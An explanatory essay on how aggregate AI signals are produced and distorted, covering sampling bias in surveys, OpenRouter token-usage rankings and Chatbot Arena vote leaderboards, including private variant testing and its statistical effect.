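# What outsiders need to know to trust aggregate signals about AI systems

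## How an aggregate signal is made and where it can be distorted

An aggregate signal is a number, rate or ranking computed from many observations, such as votes, requests or incident reports. Such signals provide much of what the public knows about how people use AI systems, how good the systems are and how often they cause harm.

Five kinds of aggregate signal are common. Usage rankings order AI models by how much people use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, publishes one. Vote leaderboards order models by whose answers people prefer. On Chatbot Arena, the most influential, visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Incident counts add up reports of harm involving AI. Safety rates, which companies publish about their own systems, divide harms by exposure, the amount of use during which a harm could occur. An example is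 crashes per million miles driven. Preference data, which outsiders seldom see, record which of two or more AI answers a person or model judged better. Developers condense these data into scores that guide the training of chatbots.

Outsiders usually get the final number and little else. To judge it, they need to know where the observations came from and how they were selected, filtered and weighted.

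### From observation to published number

Nearly every aggregate signal is made in the same five steps. Only some people or events can enter it. Someone records part of what could enter, filters the records, weights what is left, and publishes a result. Survey researchers have long catalogued the errors that arise in this process, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts their catalogue to the data that people leave behind on online platforms. It separates errors of representation, where the wrong mix of people or events gets in, from errors of measurement, where the record fails to capture what the researcher wanted to know.

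Coverage is the share of the relevant people, requests or events that could enter the signal. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page on how people use ChatGPT, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. OpenAI warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. Collecting more messages from individual accounts would not correct this underrepresentation.

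Then somebody has to record the event. The reporting rate, the share of real events that people notice and record, is rarely 100%, and it distorts the signal when it differs between good events and bad ones. On the auction site eBay, 99% of feedback was positive. But when Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions there, they estimated that buyers were satisfied only 78.9% of the time and neutral or mildly dissatisfied another 20.4% (*Estimating trading risks through online feedback*, University of Maryland, 2008). Unhappy traders seem to have kept quiet more often, perhaps partly because they feared a bad review in return. The 78.9% comes from a model of who stays silent, since nobody asked the silent buyers, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the model were off by a fair amount.

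Filtering can change what a number describes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The sample excludes banned users, users under 18 and anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days. There are sensible reasons for this (a percentage increase from zero is undefined, for example), but it means the 50% describes people who used ChatGPT in their first month rather than everyone who opened an account.

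Weighting determines how much each remaining record counts. A usage ranking that counts requests gives a company sending a million a day a million times the weight of a person sending one, while a ranking that counts customers weights them equally. Survey researchers use weights to make a lopsided sample resemble the population, but this works only for the traits they weight on. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a Covid-19 survey that recruited Americans through Facebook and did not weight on education. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so the survey overestimated vaccination.

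The last step is publication, where selective reporting, or withholding some results because of what they show, can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the version they chose. Arena, the organisation behind the site, estimates the resulting gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new votes come in.

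### A satisfaction survey that misses by 15 points

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 60% are satisfied. Of the 6,000 satisfied users, 10% leave a rating, which makes 600 positive ratings. Of the 4,000 dissatisfied users, 5% do, which makes 200 negative ones. The company has 800 ratings, 75% of them positive, and announces that 75% of its users are satisfied.

Disclosing the sample size would not help readers detect this distortion. With 800 ratings, the usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a careful reader would conclude that the true figure lies between 72% and 78%. A million users with the same rating habits would produce 80,000 ratings and a margin of 0.3 points, but the result would still be around 75%, so the reader would be more confident in an equally wrong estimate.

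The overall response rate, 8%, is more useful, though only as a warning. The other 9,200 users did not respond, so the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 6%, if all of them were dissatisfied, to 98%, if all were satisfied.

Response rates by group expose the error. Anyone who knows that 10% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users responded can divide 600 by 0.10 and 200 by 0.05 to get 6,000 satisfied and 4,000 dissatisfied users, or 60% satisfied. But a company usually doesn't know which of the users who didn't respond are satisfied. The response rates it can compute, for groups such as paying and free users, correct the figure only to the extent that satisfaction differs between those groups rather than within them. A random sample avoids this problem if nearly everyone in it answers. If the company picks 400 users at random and all of them answer, the result will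 probably be within 5 points of 60%, with half as many ratings as before.

Bradley and colleagues use a formula that shows why so small a difference in behaviour does so much damage:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. ρ is the correlation between whether a person answers and what their answer would be. In the example, N is 10,000, n is 800 and σ is 0.49, so an error of 0.15 requires a ρ of only 0.09. Few people would notice a correlation that weak, but it makes the 800 ratings only about as accurate as a random sample of 11 people.

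The real survey did no better. It collected about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with a first vaccine dose by 17 points compared with official counts. In the same month, a poll of about 1,000 carefully recruited people was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues estimated that at one point the larger survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar case in India in 2021, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37 points on average and one with 2,700 was off by 14.

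*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, concedes that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy but defends the Facebook survey as a way to follow trends, a use the formula does not assess. This defence is reasonable for many biased numbers, provided the bias stays constant. A survey that always reads 15 points too high still measures changes correctly. But the Facebook survey's overestimate of vaccination grew from a few points in January to 17 in May.

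### Random error, biased selection and manipulation

Random error is the part of a score that is due to chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model in Chatbot Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. More votes reduce this error, but slowly, because it takes four times as many to cut the margin of error in half. Selective reporting can turn random error into bias. If a company submits two equally good entries, each with a margin of error of 20 points, and publishes only the higher score, that score will be about 6 points too high on average.

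The satisfaction survey went wrong because of biased selection, which more data of the same kind would not correct. The bias need not have been deliberate, since the company may have put a rating button in the app in good faith.

Manipulation means deliberately altering the inputs to change the published figure. If the company's marketing department used 200 fake accounts to leave positive ratings, the figure would rise from 75% to 80%. If a rival used 200 fake accounts to leave negative ones, it would fall to exactly 60%, which would be correct only by accident. Unlike random error, manipulators also adapt to defences. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags visitors whose choices look too unusual. An attacker who usually votes like everybody else would be harder to catch. Honest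 enthusiasts for one company can also vote in much the same way as people hired to support it, so the vote records alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Vote leaderboards have to turn contests into scores. Counting wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents, and some pairs may never have met at all. The usual answer is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score for each competitor. If competitor i has the score s_i and competitor j has the score s_j, then

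P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score on a leaderboard doesn't change any prediction. To find the scores, a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded wins and losses most probable.

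The formula fills in missing contests by making the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula gives A odds of 6 to 1 against C, or an 86% chance of winning, even if nobody has compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that it misstates the odds between closely related models. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive contests with the smaller one, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The researchers attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, so that voters compare just those details and their votes split more unevenly. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a company that wants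 to know by how much its new version beats the old one.

The model also assumes that the votes on each pair are typical of the comparisons the score is supposed to represent. Suppose one chatbot beats another 70% of the time on coding questions and 40% of the time on writing questions. If voters ask equal numbers of each, it wins 55% overall and ranks above its rival. If 80% of the questions are about writing, it wins 46% and ranks below, even though neither chatbot's answers to any question have changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the score depends in part on the sampling scheme.

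Chatbot Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. This is easy to correct because the site sets the probability of showing each pair, and Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one divided by that probability. The site doesn't know the equivalent probabilities for which kinds of people vote or what they ask, so it can't correct for those in the same way. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that scores also become unstable if comparisons are sparse or link the competitors poorly. The basic formula also gives careless and careful voters the same weight.

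Developers also use this formula to train chatbots. They first train a reward model, an AI model that learns from preference data, usually with Bradley–Terry, to score any answer. They then use those scores to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

### Correct calculation, complete inputs and valid measurement

An outsider who asks whether a number can be trusted may want to establish any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

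Trusting an aggregate signal partly means trusting that it was calculated correctly. To check this, an outsider needs the data, the code and the rules used in the calculation. *Chatbot Arena* came with a commitment to open data and code, which lets other people recalculate the scores if they also know the rules. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side and drops every vote for "both bad". Someone who counted ties differently would get somewhat different scores, though neither calculation would be wrong. The satisfaction survey's figure is calculated correctly, since 600 divided by 800 is 75%.

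The inputs must also be complete. Suppose the company had quietly deleted 100 of the negative ratings before releasing its file. The figure would be 86%, and everyone who downloaded the file and repeated the calculation would confirm it. Catching this takes reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same events and explaining any difference. Singh and colleagues did something close to this when they compared the official list of 47 models retired from Chatbot Arena with the models that had almost stopped appearing there. They counted 205 that the site had dropped without notice.

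The last is that the number measures what its publisher claims. Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) that AI researchers should borrow from the social sciences, where people have debated for decades whether questionnaires measure what they are meant to measure. Voters may choose an answer for its layout, so *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, estimates the ranking again after accounting for differences in presentation. Raters can also reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

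Some ratings may not measure anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. This was an extreme example, chosen from 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. But in a second dataset, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

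Validity often depends on how a figure is labeled. The company could defend "75% of ratings were positive" before any auditor, because it accurately describes the 800 ratings. But people would repeat the figure as "75% of users are satisfied," which is false.

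## Model rankings based on usage

In its August 2026 announcement that it was joining the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) said it passes more than 10 trillion tokens a day to AI models, from over 10 million developers and companies. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies usually bill by the token. Every request passes through OpenRouter's own systems, so the reporting rate for traffic on the platform should be close to 100% without anyone having to remember or report their usage. The doubts about its rankings concern coverage, filtering and weighting.

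### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* orders models by the number of tokens they processed, counting both the prompt (everything the customer sends) and the completion (everything the model writes back). OpenRouter adds up the tokens by day and publishes totals for the latest complete day, the last seven days and the last thirty. A separate "trending" list ranks models by percentage growth from one seven-day period to the next and leaves out models with fewer than a million tokens.

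A model's rank can depend heavily on the time window. In OpenRouter's snapshot from late October 2026, a test model called Space Bunny Alpha ranked third over thirty days, with 46.9 trillion tokens, but was not in the top ten over the last seven days.

OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions of a model separately. In that October week, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, while the paid version had 1.47 trillion. Combined, they would have ranked third, ahead of GLM 5.3 Flash, which had 13.8 trillion. However, the separate listings let readers see that about 90% of the model's tokens were free.

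OpenRouter removes requests that a user or app keeps private before it totals usage. OpenRouter's *Data API*, the documentation for downloading the figures, adds that the public data exclude private models and "zero-data-retention" traffic, where the provider agrees not to store what customers send. Neither page gives the share of traffic that these exclusions remove. Hospitals and law firms have more reason than hobbyists to keep their requests private, so the exclusions may well tilt the rankings towards models that hobbyists prefer, but outsiders can't check this.

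### Tokens, requests, users and spending

The leaderboard counts tokens, but the market share chart on the same page counts requests. In the October snapshot, Tencent's Hy4 preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tied at 9 trillion tokens for the week, but Tencent had 1.8% of requests and OpenAI had 18.5%.

Part of the gap comes from OpenAI having many other models on the platform. But Tencent's requests must also have been unusually long. If they had been of average length, 1.8% of requests would have meant 1.8% of tokens, and OpenRouter would have processed at least 500 trillion tokens that week. Its record a month earlier was 146 trillion, according to *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026), part of the Chinese news site DoNews' weekly coverage of the rankings.

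By contrast, Jev 1.13 had 603 million requests in a week in OpenRouter's count for the 10,000-token band, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Luna, but it did not make the top ten by tokens. Its answers are tiny because it returns a choice, a score or a probability instead of text, as DoNews explains.

Neither unit measures the number of users. Suppose two models each have 1,000 users, and each user sends ten questions of 100 tokens. Model A's answers are 400 tokens long and it costs $10 per million tokens. Model B's answers are 1,200 tokens long and it costs $2 per million tokens.

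| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens | 5 million | 13 million |
| Spending | $50 | $26 |

Model B leads by a wide margin on tokens, Model A leads on spending, and they tie on users and requests. Which unit is best depends on the question. An investor would probably look at spending, while a regulator assessing how many people a faulty model could reach would look at users.

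OpenRouter publishes a little data on spending, including the leading models for each task by share of spend. Token counts are a poor substitute for this data. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models, because the company charges a flat fee of around 5%.

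The unit can also change without much warning. In March 2026 OpenRouter said its market share chart compared token share. By September the chart compared shares of text requests, but the method notes on the page did not mention the switch. Readers comparing the two charts could have mistaken the change in unit for a change in the market.

### Free offers and unnamed models

A free offer can take a model to the top of a usage ranking within days. In August 2026 an unnamed company put a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter at no charge. The model processed 11.6 trillion tokens in its first three days, enough to tie for first place for the whole week, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026). More than half of the platform's growth that week came from Ox Alpha.

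Ox Alpha's usage count reflected real use, but it is weak evidence of how many users would have paid for the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the provider kept every prompt, so users did give something in return for free access.

OpenRouter's model page *Ox Alpha* attributes the model only to a third party that chose to stay anonymous during the preview. Companies often test models this way before launch. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) identifies some of these models. Hunter Alpha was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and Polaris Alpha was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Others on the same page, such as Pony Alpha and Owl Alpha, still have no named maker.

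While a model's maker is undisclosed, its tokens don't count towards that maker's total, which can distort comparisons between companies or countries. In the last full week of September 2026, Chinese models had 63.0% of the tokens in the top 20 and American models had 23.3%, by DoNews' count. Space Bunny Alpha, which was free at the time, had another 12.2%. No company had claimed it, but outside testers found that it split 50 test strings into exactly as many tokens as models from MiniMax, a Chinese company. If MiniMax made it, the Chinese share was about 75%.

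### Large customers and wordy models

Counting tokens gives the heaviest users the most weight. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's data by its own staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, charts how much traffic involved models calling outside tools. The web version attributes a jump in May 2025 largely to one sizable account. The paper has the same chart but leaves out this explanation.

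OpenRouter publishes usage totals for apps that identify themselves when they send requests, including a plugin by the programmer Simon Willison. In *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, Willison (2025) guessed from the plugin's totals that "someone" had been running a lot of traffic through one model, Qwen 3 14B. He could only guess because even the plugin's author sees no breakdown by customer.

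OpenRouter's public list of leading apps also doesn't show how many customers each app has. In the September snapshot, an agent called Hermes Agent accounted for 1.61 trillion tokens, about 35% of the total for the top ten apps, but that usage could come from a handful of customers or a million. The list also includes only apps that opt in.

A single large customer can change a model's rank. If one customer had supplied half of GPT-6 Luna's 9 trillion tokens in that October week, losing that customer to another model would have moved Luna from a tie for fifth place to outside the top ten, even though everyone else was still using it as before.

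Wordy answers usually matter less than in the example of Models A and B, because real prompts are much longer. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 the average request had over 6,000 prompt tokens and only about 400 completion tokens. For a single request of that size, tripling the answer's length would raise the total from 6,400 tokens to 7,200, or 12.5%. But in a long chat or coding session, the app typically sends earlier answers back with each new prompt, so OpenRouter counts the same wordy answer many times.

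Token counts also depend on the provider, because providers split text in different ways and OpenRouter uses each provider's own count. If one provider's method splits the same text into 20% more tokens, its models are credited with 20% more usage in the rankings. OpenRouter warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable, but it still ranks their models in one list.

### Whether OpenRouter's customers are typical

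*State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers had records of billions of requests, including the time, model and number of tokens for each, but did not see any prompts or answers.

Aubakirova and colleagues twice call this traffic representative, once as "a representative cross-section" of how developers and end-users use language models. In their limitations section, however, they call it a partial view from one platform and say it leaves out enterprise use, models that people run on their own machines, and companies' internal systems.

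The study doesn't compare OpenRouter's customers with a sample of all AI users, and its 100 trillion tokens don't make up for that, just as a large sample didn't make the Facebook vaccination survey accurate. The data exclude use of the ChatGPT app and access that companies buy directly from OpenAI. Developers who are happy with one provider have little reason to use a router, so OpenRouter probably attracts people who like to switch models or want lower prices. By September 2026, OpenRouter itself was warning readers that its rankings did not describe the whole market.

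The study's figures also suggest an unusual customer base. Accounts billed in Singapore, a country of about six million people, supplied 9.2% of tokens, compared with 6.0% for China and 1.6% for India, though Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that billing addresses are an imperfect guide to where users are. They also found that small models were losing share, but they concede that total use of small models may have grown, since small models are the ones people most often run themselves.

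The findings about what people use AI for come from a much smaller sample. One finding is that roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens processed by open models, whose weights anyone can download. To get such figures, OpenRouter used Google software to label about 0.25% of prompts and answers. The sample was random, but according to the paper, it came only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. These customers may well use AI differently from those who refused. The web version's description of the method doesn't mention the discount.

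The software also read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. That is around 250 tokens of English, or about 4% of an average prompt and 1% of a 20,000-token coding prompt. Apps often put their standing instructions at the beginning, so some labels may describe the app better than they describe the customer's request.

Some of the published figures are also hard to interpret. Aubakirova and colleagues write that Anthropic had over 60% of spending on programming for most of the period, but the chart's caption calls the same data a share of requests. The chart also omits xAI, which had substantial usage but had given its model away for a time. In the web version, the United States has 47.17% of tokens and Canada has 1.90%, a total of 49.07%, but North America as a whole has 47.22%. The country and regional tables may cover slightly different dates, but the study doesn't disclose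 enough to reconcile them.

The study covers 2025, so even if it was accurate, it is now out of date. According to DoNews, weekly traffic grew from 6.4 trillion tokens in early January 2026 to 146 trillion in late September, so most of the current volume comes from customers or uses that the study could not have covered.

### Downloads and stars

Download counts capture some of the use that OpenRouter misses, but they don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counts requests for particular files, such as the configuration file that comes with most models. A server that fetches a model every hour can therefore add 24 downloads a day without any new users, while a company that downloads the model once and serves a million people with it adds only one download.

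GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lets users bookmark a project with a star, and developers often treat star counts as a sign of popularity. Stars are free to give, and some people sell them. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched activity from 2019 to 2024 for suspicious patterns and identified six million suspected fakes. Most of these promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or stole passwords, but some promoted AI projects. Faking traffic on OpenRouter, by contrast, costs money unless the model is free.

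### Disclosures that would settle the doubts

OpenRouter discloses more than many publishers of rankings. Its method notes are clear, and anyone with an account can download daily totals since January 2025 for the 50 most-used models. Readers can use this information to check the order of the models, but not to resolve doubts about where the tokens came from.

| Doubt | Disclosure that would settle it | What OpenRouter publishes |
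|---|---|---|
| A few customers supply most of a model's traffic | The share of its tokens from its largest customer and its ten largest | Totals for apps that opt in |
| People use a model only because it is free | Free and paid tokens for every model | Separate entries for free versions, but no "free" label on Space Bunny Alpha |
| Private traffic favours different models | The share of tokens and requests excluded as private | The rule, without the amount |
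| A few heavy users look like wide adoption | The number of accounts that used each model | The number of customers on the whole platform |
| A new method looks like a change in the market | A dated list of changes, with old and new figures side by side | The current method |

OpenRouter could probably produce all of this from records it already has. *State of AI* includes charts of how many of a model's users came back in later months, which require counting users for each model. OpenRouter could publish the concentration figures without naming customers, although a model with very few customers might need an exemption because a percentage alone could identify one of them.

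Customer concentration seems the most useful place to start. A model with 9 trillion tokens from ten companies could lose its place if one of them switched models, while a model with the same total from 100,000 developers is much more secure. At present, the two would look identical on the leaderboard.

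## Model rankings based on users' votes

Unlike usage rankings, vote leaderboards take price and reputation out of the comparison. The best known, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its visitors had made more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026.

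### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from "Model A" and "Model B", and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the top model was then beating the 20th-ranked one 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 points. With margins this small, removing a few votes can change the order at the top, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found.

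Arena doesn't count every vote, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists its filters by date. Since July 2025, the site has capped how many votes it counts on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). Since September 2025, it has excluded people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, who may include some of the cheats that *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) warns about.

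The calculation also adjusts for presentation. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which estimates how much voters reward length, headers, bold text and lists, and removes that effect from the scores. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying it by default to its search leaderboard because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

Arena's votes now also come from ordinary chats, in which a visitor picks a model to talk to. Arena has turned 10% of these chats into blind comparisons since March 2026 and has counted the votes since May. The prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Arena noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. It now estimates and corrects for both biases, which an outsider could not have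 spotted from the leaderboard.

Arena gives each model a score with a confidence interval, a unique rank, and a "rank spread", which is the range of places the model could plausibly hold. The best place in that range is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own. Readers who check the spread can see which models are effectively tied, but headlines about a new top model will probably omit it.

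### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2025, remains the most detailed outside investigation of the site. It covers about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 companies and labs between January 2024 and April 2025. It combines Arena's public data with past versions of the leaderboard, comparisons scraped from the site, and prompts that visitors sent to the researchers' own models.

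Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions of its models under codenames on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4. It tested another 16 on the leaderboard for image questions, for a total of 43. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard, while academic labs tested none. Companies saw the scores privately and did not have to publish them. Meta made one version public, and it took second place.

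That version differed from the Llama 4 that the public could download. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the downloadable version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons.

LMArena's operators did not dispute the figure of 27 in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They denied favouring large companies, arguing that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for and that larger labs submit more because they develop more. They also pointed out that they had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, so the practice was not secret.

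This answers part of the charge, because anyone who read the policy could learn about private testing. But LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version left this unclear and that a small lab may not have known to ask.

Several of the critics had an interest too, which they disclosed. They worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including vision models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Some of these were part of the study, in which Cohere submitted four private variants to the main leaderboard to measure what a company could gain by doing so. The researchers said Cohere had never tested privately before.

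Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a company submits N equally good model variants, each with a true score of s. Each variant's measured score is s plus random noise, because each is tested on a different sample of voters and prompts. The noise averages zero, so a company that submits one variant and publishes its score gets s on average. A company that publishes the highest of N scores gets s plus the largest of N noise values, which is usually positive.

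The size of the gain follows from the normal distribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that one noise value falls below x is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the values are independent, the chance that all N fall below x is Φ(x/σ) to the power N. The average of the largest value is then

gain = σ × m(N), where m(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

and φ is the familiar bell curve. For 27 variants m(N) is almost exactly 2, so with noise of 10 points the published score will be about 20 points too high on average. Put another way, a single variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring 20 or more points too high, but with 27 variants there is a 46% chance that at least one of them will.

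| Variants tested | m(N) | Average gain, noise of 10 points | Average gain, noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The gain rises quickly with the first few variants and then flattens. With noise of 10 points, testing 27 variants produces a gain of 20 points, and testing 50 would add only 2.5 more. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of about three variants at a time, which would reduce this gain to 8.5 points.

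LMArena's own estimate of a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes fits the last column. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about the size of the noise, which depends on the number of votes. If the noise is 5 points at 3,000 votes, it is about 8.7 points at 1,000, the minimum in Arena's current policy. The best of 27 would then be about 17 points too high, which is a lot compared with the 56-point gap between first place and 20th.

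LMArena had a stronger case when it objected to a much larger figure. In the summary of their simulation, Singh and colleagues report that 10 variants add about 100 points, but in their main text, 20 variants add about 50. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, so neither number was an estimate of what happens on the site.

Singh and colleagues also tested this in practice, with two identical copies of a model that scored 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was within the expected noise. That is true, but because the site sorts models by score, a company that publishes 1069 and withholds 1052 still gets a higher place without having a better model. The intervals, roughly 20 points either way, also imply noise of about 10 points, so the calculation above is realistic for a model with that few votes.

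### When picking the best is useful

In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Judging by the intervals, the 38-point gap is a little more than two standard deviations, so at least some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

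LMArena defended private testing by arguing that a company helps its users when it finds and releases its best version. The Decoder quoted the operators calling this "a positive thing". To estimate how much of a lead this argument can justify, suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ. The best of N measured scores will then be about m(N) × √(τ² + σ²) above the family average, and a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead will be real.

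If τ and σ are both 10 points, the highest score among 27 variants will be about 28 points above average, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. If the variants differ more, with τ at 20, that gap grows to about 45 points, of which only 9 are luck. The leaderboard shows only the total, so a reader cannot tell how much is luck.

Fresh votes can separate a model's real advantage from its luck, because only the real advantage should persist in new votes. LMArena argued that the bias from luck therefore "quickly goes to zero". The speed depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it does, a model that gained 11 points by luck over its first 3,000 votes would still have 5.5 of them after another 3,000, and would need 27,000 new votes in total to get down to about 1 point. Dropping the old votes would remove the bias at once. Arena can do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable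 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

Companies can also benefit from luck by publicly releasing several near-identical models and advertising the one that does best. Hays and colleagues proved that this can help a company even when voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In their simulations fitted to Arena data, some models rose in the rankings when one or a few copies were added. They propose that each company rank its own models when it submits them. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. For example, if a company ranks copy A above copy B, but A scores 1400 and B scores 1415, both get 1400. The method works only if the company can't change its order after seeing the votes.

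### Unequal sampling and access to data

The operators decide how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in about 34% of comparisons on their busiest days, while the most-shown model from Reka, a small startup, peaked at 3.3%. One-day peaks exaggerate the difference, but the totals were also lopsided. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

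LMArena objected to the figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share and said the true share for open models was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count 41 fully open-source models, which had 8.9%, separately from open-weight models. The two groups together had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena conceded that it sampled models unequally. It said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. Elsewhere, it told visitors that it also favoured new models to score them sooner. Unequal sampling needn't distort the scores, since LMArena gives less weight to votes on models that appear often. But a model with more votes has a narrower confidence interval, and its maker sees more prompts.

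The prompts that visitors send may be valuable. Companies that serve their own models receive every prompt sent to those models, while under the policy at the time, developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Extra variants bring in more prompts, and Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

To measure the value of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a mid-sized model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. Another AI model then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

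| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled while its general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that the model had learned what Arena's visitors ask for rather than improved overall. Repeated prompts may be one reason, as 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

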